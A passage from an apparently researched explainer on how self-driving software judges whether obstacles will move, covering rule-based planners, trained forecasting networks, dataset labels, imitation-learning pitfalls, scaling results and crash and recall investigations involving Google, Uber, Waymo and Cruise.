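In this design, people still choose the measurements and define what counts as blocking, while training determines how much each measurement matters. The second model can be a deep network or a set of decision trees. A decision tree puts the measurements through a series of branching tests, each much like a written rule, to reach a number. Adding up the numbers from all the trees gives the probability. The tests still use thresholds, but the training examples set them, and one cue can outweigh another. Autoware's rules, by contrast, make no distinction between a car with its bonnet open and any other car 90 metres from a traffic light.

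In the patent's claims, the second model runs only on objects that the first has classified as vehicles, so it would be no help with the tree. A more recent Chinese patent application, *Obstacle detour judging method and system for sanitation vehicle edge cleaning scene*, describes a system that labels every obstacle a street-sweeping truck meets as "bypassable" or "non-bypassable". The system gives each label a level of confidence, using evidence such as the obstacle's motion, its lamps and a simple map. Fixed rules with high priority can override the result.

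In the Baidu application, Jiang and colleagues rely on what other drivers do instead of classifying the obstruction. They observe that software often has difficulty deducing why a road is blocked, and that in most instances such software may end up deferring to a human driver. Their system can recognise an obstruction from the speed and direction of surrounding vehicles, then work out a path from the way they get round it. For this manoeuvre, the system replaces its normal driving rules with a second set, so the car may break its usual lane rules to follow the other vehicles.

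Drivers ahead can often see things that the car can't, such as a worker waving traffic through. But on an empty street at night, the car has nobody to follow round a fallen tree. A driver who passes a stopped school bus may also be breaking the law, so the second set of rules must still include the duty to stop.

### Why more rules don't finish the job

Changing a threshold usually reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. At 7 metres per car, Autoware's 100-metre distance to a traffic light covers a queue of about 14 cars. If engineers cut it to 30 metres, the self-driving car could get past more broken-down vehicles, but the rule would cover only the first four cars in the queue. The module would have to judge the fifth by the other conditions, and if it were set to go round ambiguous vehicles, the self-driving car might pull out beside a queue that was about to move.

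A threshold can also have unintended effects. *Too Afraid to Drive* describes a sideways safety margin in Apollo's lane-change code that was wider than half a lane. As a result, Apollo treated a car following directly behind it as blocking the lane change and stayed where it was.

The number of exceptions also tends to grow. In April 2024, Autoware Foundation's *behavior path avoidance module* supported only vehicles and relied heavily on whether they stood in the centre of the lane. The later version covers pedestrians, bicycles and unknown objects, and its overview lists 14 conditions. If each were a yes-or-no question, there would be 16,384 combinations of answers, too many for anyone to think through one by one, though many would never occur.

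Apollo's developers divide driving into scenarios, such as following a lane, pulling over or turning round at a dead end, each with its own stages and tasks. Baidu's *开发者说丨Planning 模块源代码分析*, a developer article about the planning code, says this design may miss special scenes and proposes to keep adding scenarios. But adding scenarios can't help a car in a scene that nobody has encountered or imagined before.

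A new rule may also expose an assumption elsewhere in the code. The developer behind the Apollo notes wanted the car to overtake slow vehicles, and first changed the test for what counts as static. The car pulled out but stayed at the speed of the vehicle it was meant to overtake. The cause was that the code that sets the limits of the path did not yet handle moving obstacles, which a comment listed as future work. After the developer changed that code too, the car overtook.

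Finally, two sensible rules can conflict. A rule against crossing the centre line keeps the car behind the tree, while a rule against obstructing traffic requires it to move. Unless the engineers have specified which rule takes priority, the outcome may depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the order in which the software checks them.

### Ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) propose a way to settle such conflicts in advance. They developed it for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which is owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. Each rule in a "rulebook" measures how badly a possible outcome violates some requirement, for example by the number of metres driven on the wrong side of the road. The engineers then rank the rules by priority.

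Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, there is a higher-ranked rule that A violates less. The ranking is a pre-order, so engineers can give two rules the same rank or leave them unranked relative to each other. Censi and colleagues also work out which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints already in it, so that engineers can add rules without undoing earlier safety rules.

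Suppose a rulebook has three rules, from highest to lowest priority: avoid collisions, don't cross the centre line unlawfully, and avoid delay. A car has stopped at a fallen tree, and the oncoming lane is clear. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Collision | Unlawful metres over the line | Seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a crew | 0 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Pass, if the tree doesn't count as an obstruction | 0 | 20 | 10 |
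| Pass, if the tree counts as an obstruction | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the software doesn't count the tree as an obstruction, the car waits, even if the crew takes a week, because under a strict ranking no amount of delay can outweigh a single metre over the line. The waiting calculation measures the penalty for passing in seconds, so there the car eventually stops waiting and passes.

If the software counts the tree as an obstruction, the crossing is lawful under a rule like the Texas one, so it no longer breaks the second rule. Passing then scores as well as waiting on the first two rules and better on the third, so the car passes the tree.

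The zeros in the collision column raise a similar difficulty. Passing always carries some risk, so if the top rule measured risk exactly, the car would always wait. Engineers would have to treat risks below a certain level as zero, which means choosing another threshold.

The ranking therefore works only if perception gets the facts right. If the software wrongly classes a paused bus as a lasting obstruction, the same rules will send the car round it. Even a highly ranked rule about school buses has no effect until perception detects the flashing red lights. The ranking itself can also be wrong, for example if it puts progress above the duty to stay stopped. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a car's mistake came from perception or from the ranking, a question that arises with Waymo's recall over school buses.

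### The case for written rules

Despite these weaknesses, written rules make a system's mistakes easier to find. If an Autoware car is still standing behind a van, an engineer can display a message that explains why the module left the van out. The case of the broken-down car is a limitation published alongside the code, so an operator can plan for it. *SafePlanner* traced some of Apollo's permanent stops to faulty conditions in the code and others to missing functions, which need different repairs.

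A developer can also fix a written rule with a small change. To make Apollo wait longer before it borrows a lane, a developer can raise the number of frames and leave the other conditions alone. Retraining a network to wait longer behind vans may also change how it behaves behind buses. With the written rule, the developer knows which setting changed but still has to test it, because even a small change can have side effects.

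Engineers can also write the tests as rules. Foretellix's *Unplanned Standing* describes an automatic check that issues a warning when a vehicle stays below a set speed for too long without a good reason. Acceptable reasons include a red light, a pedestrian near the path, and a stopped object ahead, so a car that stood behind a fallen tree all afternoon would pass. Engineers could limit how long a stopped object counts as a good reason, but a limit short enough to catch the car at the tree could also trigger a warning about a car waiting properly in a long traffic queue.

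## What do trained networks learn about an obstacle's future, and what do they miss?

Engineers train a network by showing it many examples while an algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's output resembles the right answers. The network can combine cues that nobody thought to write into rules, but it can only learn what the examples contain. The clips in driving datasets typically last 20 or 30 seconds, so they show plenty of buses finishing a turn but rarely show how a lasting blockage ends.

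### Boxes, tracks and possible paths

A trained detection network often produces the boxes, classes and speeds that perception passes on. A tracker then links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that the software treats the bus as one object. The car needs this link to measure how long the bus has stood still. If the tracker loses the bus behind a passing truck and then gives it a new identity, the measured time restarts from zero.

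*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting network built at Waymo. The network takes in five seconds of each road user's history, the lines of the road and the state of the traffic lights. It then predicts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, as a series of small movements, much as a language model predicts a text word by word. Each movement depends on what all eight did in the previous steps, so if a pedestrian steps out in one predicted future, a bus can stop in that future.

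In one test, Baniodeh and colleagues ran the network 64 times per scene and grouped the predictions into 12 representative paths for each road user, each with a probability. For example, if a paused bus finished its turn in 48 of the 64 runs, the paths in which it finishes would have a combined probability of 75%.

A forecast like this could supply the starting probability, p, for the waiting calculation. With that calculation's invented numbers, a blockage that clears by itself has a 67% chance of ending within 11 seconds, and a lasting one has a 0.6% chance. If the network gave the bus a 60% chance of moving off in that time, p would be about 0.9.

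The forecast is less useful for telling a lasting blockage from one that clears slowly. A delivery van that stays for five minutes on average has a 3.6% chance of leaving within 11 seconds, so a correct forecast for the van is almost the same as one for a felled tree. The network also receives only five seconds of history. If nothing else in the scene changes, its input is the same whether a bus has stood still for ten seconds or ten minutes. The network therefore can't lower p as the wait goes on, so other software has to track the waiting time.

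### Moving, stopped or parked

Among widely used datasets, nuScenes comes closest to labeling temporal status. nuTonomy, the company behind the rulebooks, built it from 1,000 street scenes in Boston and Singapore. Annotators marked vehicles as "moving", "stopped" or "parked". Supervisely, which makes annotation software, describes such labels as properties that can change while the object's class stays the same. Going by the names, a stopped vehicle will soon go on and a parked one won't, but a bus with a broken axle fits neither label well.

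The statistical summary *data card nuScenes* lists 420,226 parked labels, 149,203 moving and 65,975 stopped. "Stopped" is the rarest, at about 10%, although it is the one that should make a car behind the vehicle wait.

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, explain how the benchmark scores these labels. The attribute error is the share of labels that a detector gets wrong, counting only objects that it has located to within two metres. This error is one part of the overall score:

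NDS = [5 × mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))] / 10

Here mAP measures how reliably the detector finds objects, and the sum covers five errors, in position, size, heading, speed and attribute. The attribute error, which covers status labels, therefore accounts for a tenth of the total.

*OmniScene* (2025) reports attribute errors of about 0.19 for three networks, including its own, so they mislabel nearly one object in five. Perfect attribute labels would raise OmniScene's overall score only from 0.526 to 0.545. A team competing on the leaderboard would probably gain more by working on something else.

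The figure of 0.19 is an average over classes that also cover whether bicycles have riders and whether pedestrians are sitting or standing, so it doesn't measure how often the networks confuse stopped vehicles with parked ones. A network that called every stopped vehicle "parked" and made no other mistake would still get about 90% of the vehicle labels in nuScenes right.

Results for individual classes are older but more revealing. One of Caesar and colleagues' detectors could not judge an object's status, so they assigned each object the most common label for its class. The error was 0.36 for cars and 0.34 for buses. The best camera-only entry in the 2019 competition had an error of 0.12 for cars but 0.30 for buses. The comparison is rough because the two detectors found different sets of buses, but it suggests that the trained network judged a bus's status little better than always guessing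 the most common label.

One reason may be that the benchmark lets a detector use only half a second of earlier sensor data. That is enough to measure speed. When Caesar and colleagues gave a detector ten lidar scans instead of one, its average speed error fell from 1.21 to 0.30 metres per second. But half a second is too short for a detector to see passengers getting off or a driver walking away.

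The benchmark has since gained a measure that comes closer to what a driver needs. It compares what a planner would do with the detector's boxes to what the same planner would do with boxes drawn by people (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*). Mistaking a stopped bus for a parked one could score very badly on this measure, but only if the planner uses the status label.

Forecasting research often avoids the problem of judging whether a vehicle will move. Wang observes in a master's thesis that most work on how road users interact relies on datasets from which someone has already removed the parked vehicles. A car on the road has to identify them itself. A companion dataset to nuScenes also provides a useful label for emergency vehicles with flashing lights, but Fong and colleagues know of no study that has trained a network to predict it.

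### What a fallen tree exposes

Annotators labelled 23 classes of object in nuScenes, but the detection test uses only 10. Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and dropped those with fewer than 10,000 labels, including debris and animals. A fallen tree in the road would presumably count as debris, so a detector could miss it and still get a perfect score.

Traffic cones and barriers are among the 10 classes, but they have no status label, and the test doesn't score their speed because they are stationary. This treats both classes as permanent, but a crew can pick up a row of cones in a minute, while a barrier may stay for months.

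Trees are common in the data. In a version of nuScenes that labels individual lidar points, about 123 million points, or 11% of the total, are vegetation. Nearly all of this vegetation presumably stands beside the road. A network can therefore train on millions of points from branches and leaves without a single example of a tree blocking the road.

Researchers have partly solved this by predicting occupied space instead of boxes. The software divides the surroundings into a grid of small cubes and predicts which are full and what fills them. According to Fong and colleagues, researchers create the correct answers for training by combining many lidar scans, tracing rays through the grid to find which cubes each camera could see, and filling in the gaps. A tree trunk fills its cubes however the network labels it, so the car has a reason to stop.

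Knowing that a cube of space is occupied doesn't tell a car how long it will stay occupied. Occupancy prediction competitions also score movement, but only for eight classes, which cover pedestrians and various vehicles. A felled tree and a sheet of plastic about to blow away can both appear as a group of occupied cubes with no known class.

The tree is even harder to represent in Waymo's forecasting study, whose network forecasts only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Its inputs describe road users, lanes and traffic lights, with no separate input for debris. The network might infer that something is in the way if other cars swerve, but on an empty street it would have no such evidence. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that limited information from perception is one reason their network's improvement slows.

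### Learning a correlate instead of the cause

Even when the input contains the right information, a network may learn to rely on something else. In behavioural cloning, developers train a network to do what a human driver did in the same situation. The network can learn to use anything in the input that predicts the driver's action, whether or not that thing caused the action.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a camera that can see the dashboard. A light there comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking almost perfectly by watching the light. On the road, however, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so a pedestrian stepping out has no effect. A network that couldn't see the dashboard would have to learn from the pedestrian and would drive better with less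 information.

The researchers reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and video games by adding the player's previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with this extra input predicted recorded moves more accurately but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's past positions matched recorded driving better than one that didn't, but when the first network drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

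At a blocked road, the car needs history to judge how long the bus has been there, but that history also includes the car's own past actions, which make its next action easy to predict. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. If the car was waiting a moment ago, a copycat network predicts that it should keep waiting, and the bus has little effect on that prediction.

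De Haan and colleagues propose solving this by experiment. If the input contains n separate factors, each may or may not be a cause of the driver's action, which gives 2ⁿ possible combinations. They trained one network that can work with any combination, then either let it act with different combinations and compared the results, or asked an expert what to do in the situations where its actions varied most between combinations. Switching the dashboard light on by hand would show that the driver doesn't respond to it. Similarly, developers could change a bus's indicator in simulation and ask a driver whether that changes the decision to wait. But the factors in a real street are hard to list, and 20 of them already give more than a million combinations.

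Later methods need less experimentation. The copycat paper's approach learns entirely from recordings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked while performing the task to focus the network on the same parts of the image. It also describes an earlier method, OREO, which hides whole objects at random during training so that the network can't depend on any single one. Combining GABRIL with OREO worked better than OREO alone. Gaze data should help if a driver looks at the bus and the network has been relying on the dashboard. It helps less with an obstacle that none of the recorded drivers looked at.

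Similar shortcuts have affected research on end-to-end driving. In open-loop testing, researchers compare a planned path with what the human driver did in a recording. In closed-loop testing, they let the car follow its plan, so each decision affects the situation it faces next. Fong and colleagues describe a planner that used only the car's own past and present motion, yet matched the best results in open-loop tests on nuScenes and beat planners that also used cameras, lidar or maps. This planner could not have distinguished a bus from a tree or an empty road. It did well because a car's motion over the next three seconds is mostly a continuation of its current motion. Fong and colleagues conclude that the field should move to closed-loop simulation.

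### Cars that stop and don't restart

A network can also learn a shortcut based on the car's own speed. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes an "inertia problem", in which a trained car stops and then fails to start again. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and records its actions ten times a second. A network that learns "if stopped, stay stopped" is right in about 299 of the 300 recorded moments, and wrong only when the light turns green.

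Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on between 2 and 100 hours of simulated driving and tested them in towns with different amounts of traffic. They counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still without trying to accelerate for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as the training data grew. On most tasks, the best results came from 10 hours of data.

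They attribute this to the additional hours containing the same kind of driving. All the training data came from a program driving in one small simulated town. The program never changed lanes or overtook, so the data contained no examples of passing a stationary obstacle, and a network that copied the program perfectly would stop behind a fallen tree and never go around it.

To help stopped cars restart, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This encouraged the network to use visible cues such as free space and traffic lights instead of the speedometer, though some cars still failed to restart. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in moderate traffic, and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

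Two networks with the same design and training data also drove differently because they started from different random values. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop for no good reason and run out of time. A team that trained only one network could easily mistake its behavior for a property of the method.

These experiments used a single camera image and a small network by today's standards, so the numbers don't apply to current self-driving taxis. The imbalance in the data remains, because any recording of a car waiting contains far more moments when it stays still than when it moves off. At a fallen tree, this imbalance could keep the car from going round, and then keep it waiting after a crew has cleared the road.

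### Errors that build on one another

A cloned network also has trouble after a mistake. Human drivers mostly keep to the middle of their lane, so recordings contain few examples of a car that has drifted out of position. If the network steers slightly wrong, it reaches a situation less common in its training data, where it is more likely to err again. *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) calls this the compounding error problem and attributes it to the network never having learned to recover.

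If a network can't recover from its errors, the time it spends off course grows quickly with the length of the drive. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of going wrong in each second of a one-minute drive. If it recovers from each error within a second, it spends an average of 0.06 seconds off course. If it never recovers, the average is about 1.8 seconds, or 30 times as much. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the average time off course for a network that never recovers, but only doubles it for one that does.

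To drive round a fallen tree, a car has to cross into the oncoming lane, pass close to the branches and return. For most of that time, it is in a position that rarely appears in recordings of ordinary driving. A small error at the start may leave it halfway across with no learned way to continue.

The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers let the network drive, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, add those answers to the training data and train it again. Codevilla and colleagues used a less laborious method, disturbing the simulated driver's controls so that the recordings included corrections. Both methods produce examples of recovery, but only from situations that arise on the developers' roads or in their simulator.

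### The arithmetic of rarity

If a fleet encounters a felled tree on average once per million miles, it should encounter about 200 in 200 million miles. If the average is once per hundred million miles, it should encounter two over the same distance, with a 14% chance of encountering none. At that rate, it must drive about 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one.

Fallen trees also vary, which makes this much harder. A tree may block half the lane or the whole street, by day or at night, with or without a crew, and with or without a power cable caught in its branches. If trees blocked the road once per million miles and came in 100 equally common variants, each variant would occur only once per hundred million miles.

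The table compares three amounts of driving. Waymo's scaling study used 5.6 million miles of manual driving, and its taxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver. The last row is a rough estimate for Tesla. Its customers' cars generate the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, that is about 110 million miles a day, or 40 billion a year.

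| Miles driven | Examples of an event that occurs once per million miles | Examples of one that occurs once per 100 million miles | Tree variants never seen, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 million | 5.6 | 0.06 | 95 |
| 200 million | 200 | 2 | 14 |
| 40 billion | 40,000 | 400 | 0 |

The calculation assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. But trees fall in storms, many at once and in the same few places, so a fleet may collect a hundred similar examples. If there were 1,000 equally common variants instead of 100, the fleet with 200 million miles would still have missed about 819 of them.

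The number of training examples can also overstate their variety. Waymo's study cut its 541 million examples from 59.8 million clips using overlapping time windows, so each clip produced about nine. A felled tree in one clip would therefore appear in about nine nearly identical examples.

Developers can show the network rare examples more often during training. Caesar and colleagues found that all the leading entries in the 2019 detection competition did something like this. Repetition gives the recorded trees more weight in training, but it can't add an example of a cable in the branches if no recording contains one. Developers must also keep some examples back for testing. If they have only two examples of an event, they can train on one and test on the other, but a single test proves very little about how well the network handles that kind of event.

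If the long tail held 1,000 different kinds of event, each occurring once per hundred million miles, a car would meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. A fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 20 a week, most of a kind it had seldom or never seen.

### The case for scale

The optimistic answer is that enough data and computing power will solve these problems. Baniodeh and colleagues provide the most careful evidence for it. They trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable numbers, using seven computing budgets that covered a range of more than a hundredfold. The error in predicting movements fell steadily with the budget, following

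L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where C is the amount of computing, b is negative, and L∞ is the error that would remain however large C became.

They also worked out how best to divide a larger computing budget, C, between network size and training examples. The best network size grew in proportion to C^0.63, and the best number of examples to C^0.44. With ten times the computing, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. At any given budget, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. A smaller network suits a car, which has to run it on board and produce an answer quickly.

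The larger networks also drove better in closed-loop simulation. Each test lasted 30 seconds, and a network failed if it caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver. Failures fell as the training budget grew. A car that stopped and never restarted would fail this test, so the result is some evidence that scale reduces the inertia problem.

This seems to contradict Codevilla and colleagues, whose networks got worse with more data. The most likely explanation is that more driving data helps when it adds new situations. Their 100 hours came from a scripted driver in one simulated town, while Waymo used 447,000 hours of human driving from several cities, including roadworks, closed roads and emergency vehicles. Waymo's team also filtered out duplicates and gave its network more information about the scene.

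A smaller experiment in the study suggests a way to reduce the shortage of examples. The researchers trained some networks only on the movements of other road users, then had them predict the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of other road users' movements were as useful for training as two or three miles of the car's own driving. If a taxi recorded 30 drivers going round a fallen tree, a network could therefore learn a good deal from that one blockage. However, Waymo's cars recorded all these movements, and Baniodeh and colleagues caution that the other drivers' behaviour was related to the car's.

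An improvement in the study's main result may not mean that the network handles rare obstacles better. The result is an average over all driving, and the researchers note that uneventful situations such as driving straight dominate the data. If felled trees appeared in one example per million and the network's error on them were 100 times the average, they would contribute only 0.01% of the total error. The average error could then fall by half without the network improving on trees.

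The remaining error, L∞, may reflect real unpredictability, since nobody can know for certain when a bus driver will pull out. Baniodeh and colleagues think the more likely causes are limited data, overlapping examples and the basic scene description the network receives. If so, a richer input could lower the error. They also caution that the compute budgets they tested cover too small a range to establish a mathematical law for driving performance.

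Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, set out the company's broader argument at a research workshop in Honolulu, in a talk that *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) dates to October 2025. According to Teslarati's report of a post that followed, he argued that an end-to-end network can learn judgements that are hard to write as code, such as whether to drive round a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, or whether animals on the road intend to cross or stay where they are.

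The animal example resembles the problem of the bus and the tree. Animals standing still when the car arrives may be crossing and will soon clear the road, or they may have settled there and could stay for an hour. An end-to-end network avoids the fixed list of classes that made animals "void" in nuScenes, and it could learn directly from how drivers behave when they meet a herd lying down.

However, an example is much weaker evidence than a measured error rate, and the report gives no error rate for this judgement. It is also unclear how much the 500 years of daily driving contribute, because Tesla's software selects the most valuable parts for training, and a felled tree helps only if the software selects it. A network that learns from human drivers can still acquire the shortcuts that de Haan and colleagues described, and a larger dataset doesn't remove a misleading correlation that is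 present throughout it. Tesla can check for this in the learned simulator Elluswamy described, where engineers test new networks in closed loop.

### Cummings's objection

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, believes that the problem is more than a lack of data. In her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that driving networks and language models both make statistical guesses, and that neither can understand a situation, its context or the unobserved factors that a person would consider. On this view, a network that estimates a 70% chance that an obstacle will move can't judge whether that estimate is good enough to act on.

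Part of her argument doesn't depend on what "understanding" means. She observes that networks struggle when the world does not match their training data, and that the world keeps changing, with new kinds of vehicle and new roadworks. Her examples include a Cruise taxi that hit an articulated bus after misjudging where the bus's rear was. The rarity of some variants supports her point, since even a very large fleet will keep meeting them for the first time. The restart problem also supports it, because the network performed well on recordings for a reason that had little to do with the road ahead.

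Her stronger claim, that these systems cannot take context into account, is harder to defend. Waymo's forecasting network predicts the bus's path from both the state of the traffic lights and the movements of other road users. Those inputs are context in the ordinary sense, although they leave out the warning triangle behind the bus and the chainsaw beside the tree. Her evidence is a list of failures, mostly from 2021 to 2023, without a count of the similar situations that the cars handled correctly. Her comparison with language models is also out of date, because those models have improved enormously since she wrote.

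Her point about uncertainty is better than her point about context. A forecasting network gives probabilities, and developers can check them by counting how often buses given a 70% chance of moving do move. But this check requires many examples. If the fleet has encountered a kind of obstacle only twice, developers can't tell whether the network's probabilities for it are accurate, and the network may be just as confident as it is with an ordinary bus. The persistence filter had the same weakness when a detector missed the trunk in every frame.

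If Cummings is right, a network's errors at unusual, lasting blockages should stay high even as its average error falls, whereas the advocates of scale would expect both to fall, though perhaps at different speeds. Waymo's study reports separate curves for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Similar curves for blockages, grouped by how long they lasted, would test the two views, but they would need recordings much longer than 30 seconds.

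## What happens when a vehicle misjudges what others will do?

Crash investigations and recall filings trace a single mistake through the software, so they show more about how a car comes to hit something than an average error over millions of clips does. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report the defect and its remedy to NHTSA. The filing counts as a recall even if the defect is in driving software, which the company usually fixes by sending the cars an update.

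Manufacturers write these filings themselves, and outsiders can seldom check the stated cause against the car's data. The filings also overrepresent cases where a car moved when it should have waited, because that error may injure someone and is therefore a safety defect. Waiting too long behind a fallen tree mostly causes annoyance, so such mistakes rarely lead to a recall.

### Expecting a bus to give way

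On 14 February 2016, one of Google's test cars was preparing to turn right from El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. The right-hand lane was wide enough for two lines of traffic. Google had recently begun teaching its cars to keep close to the kerb before a right turn, as human drivers do, so that others could pass on the left. Sandbags near a storm drain blocked the car's path along the kerb.

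Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), written when Waymo was still a Google project, reports that the car then stopped, let some vehicles pass, and began angling back toward the middle of the lane at about 2 mph. The car then touched the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph.

The car had handled the sandbags sensibly, waiting for a gap and then going around them. It had detected the bus, but its software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to yield.

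A prediction like this can be a poor reason to pull out even if it is nearly always right. Suppose letting the bus pass takes 5 seconds and a collision is as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay (invented numbers). Pulling out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the bus keeps going is below 0.5%. Google's account gives no probability, so the software may have overestimated the chance that the bus would yield, or the planner may have given too little weight to the chance that it wouldn't.

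Google's engineers ran the crash and thousands of variations through a simulator, then adjusted the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than other vehicles. Google accepted some responsibility, since there would have been no collision if its car had stayed still, but also described the crash as a misunderstanding of the kind human drivers have every day. The test driver made the same mistake, which supports that description but also suggests that a human supervisor is a weak safeguard against errors that people make too.

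### A pedestrian whose past kept disappearing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, obtained the car's data and published a second-by-second account of the crash.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. The software assigned the goal based on the object's class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along that lane. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", treated them as static, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

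When an object's class changed, the software discarded its tracking history. During the last six seconds, the pedestrian's class changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
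| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's class, it treated her as an object that had just appeared. Whenever the class stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would move along the road, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It never predicted that she would keep walking across. A much simpler forecast that ignored her class and extended her track in a straight line would probably have predicted, well before the crash, that she would enter the car's lane.

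The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians.

Treating unknown objects as static works for a fallen tree, but here it made the error worse. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it treated as stationary. The pedestrian was walking from left to right, so she was moving into the car's planned path. Three-tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

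The car had detected her early enough to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and limited how abruptly it could begin. Within those limits, the car could have stopped before reaching her if it had started braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. By then, its sensors had been detecting her for more than 3 seconds.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the crash by braking within the limits. It then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres. Uber had added this pause because it was worried about false alarms. It meant the pause to give the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed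 it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

The forecast was one of several failures. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for its safety culture and for rarely checking what operators were doing.

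Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem. The strip between the carriageways had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing there. A human driver might have taken the brickwork as a hint that people crossed anyway. After the crash, the city replaced the brickwork with rocks.

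NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes new Uber software that kept an object's past locations when its class changed, and that braked in an emergency even if it could not prevent the collision. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through this version. It recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because Uber ran the test itself, on a crash that its engineers had already studied. The new version included other changes, so the test doesn't show how much keeping the past locations helped.

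### Two collisions with one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was going straight along a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane on the right. A Waymo taxi came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo taxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds, and neither injured anyone.

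Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to wrongly predicting how the pickup would move. The pickup was being towed backwards, so its steerable front wheels were at the rear. They were turned to one side, which kept the pickup at an angle to the tow truck instead of directly behind it.

Waymo doesn't describe the path its software predicted for the pickup. Most trailers swing back into line when the vehicle in front drives straight, so the software may have predicted that the pickup would leave the taxi's lane. If so, the mistake resembles that of a car waiting for a fallen tree to move, except that the taxi kept driving.

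The second collision shows a risk that human drivers create much less often. Taxis with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, so once the first taxi had hit the truck, the second was much more likely to hit it too. If each taxi had an independent 1% chance of misjudging such a truck, the probability of two failures in a row would be only one in 10,000. Waymo describes this arrangement of vehicles as exceptionally rare, which is probably true, but taxis that encounter it may still fail often.

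Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. It filed the recall, which covered 444 vehicles, after several discussions with NHTSA.

### Remembering what has gone out of sight

On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus in San Francisco pulled out of a bus stop in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi detected both the front and rear sections of the bus, but as the bus moved into the taxi's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, and the taxi ran into the back of it.

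According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, even though the rear was slowing. As a result, the taxi started braking too late.

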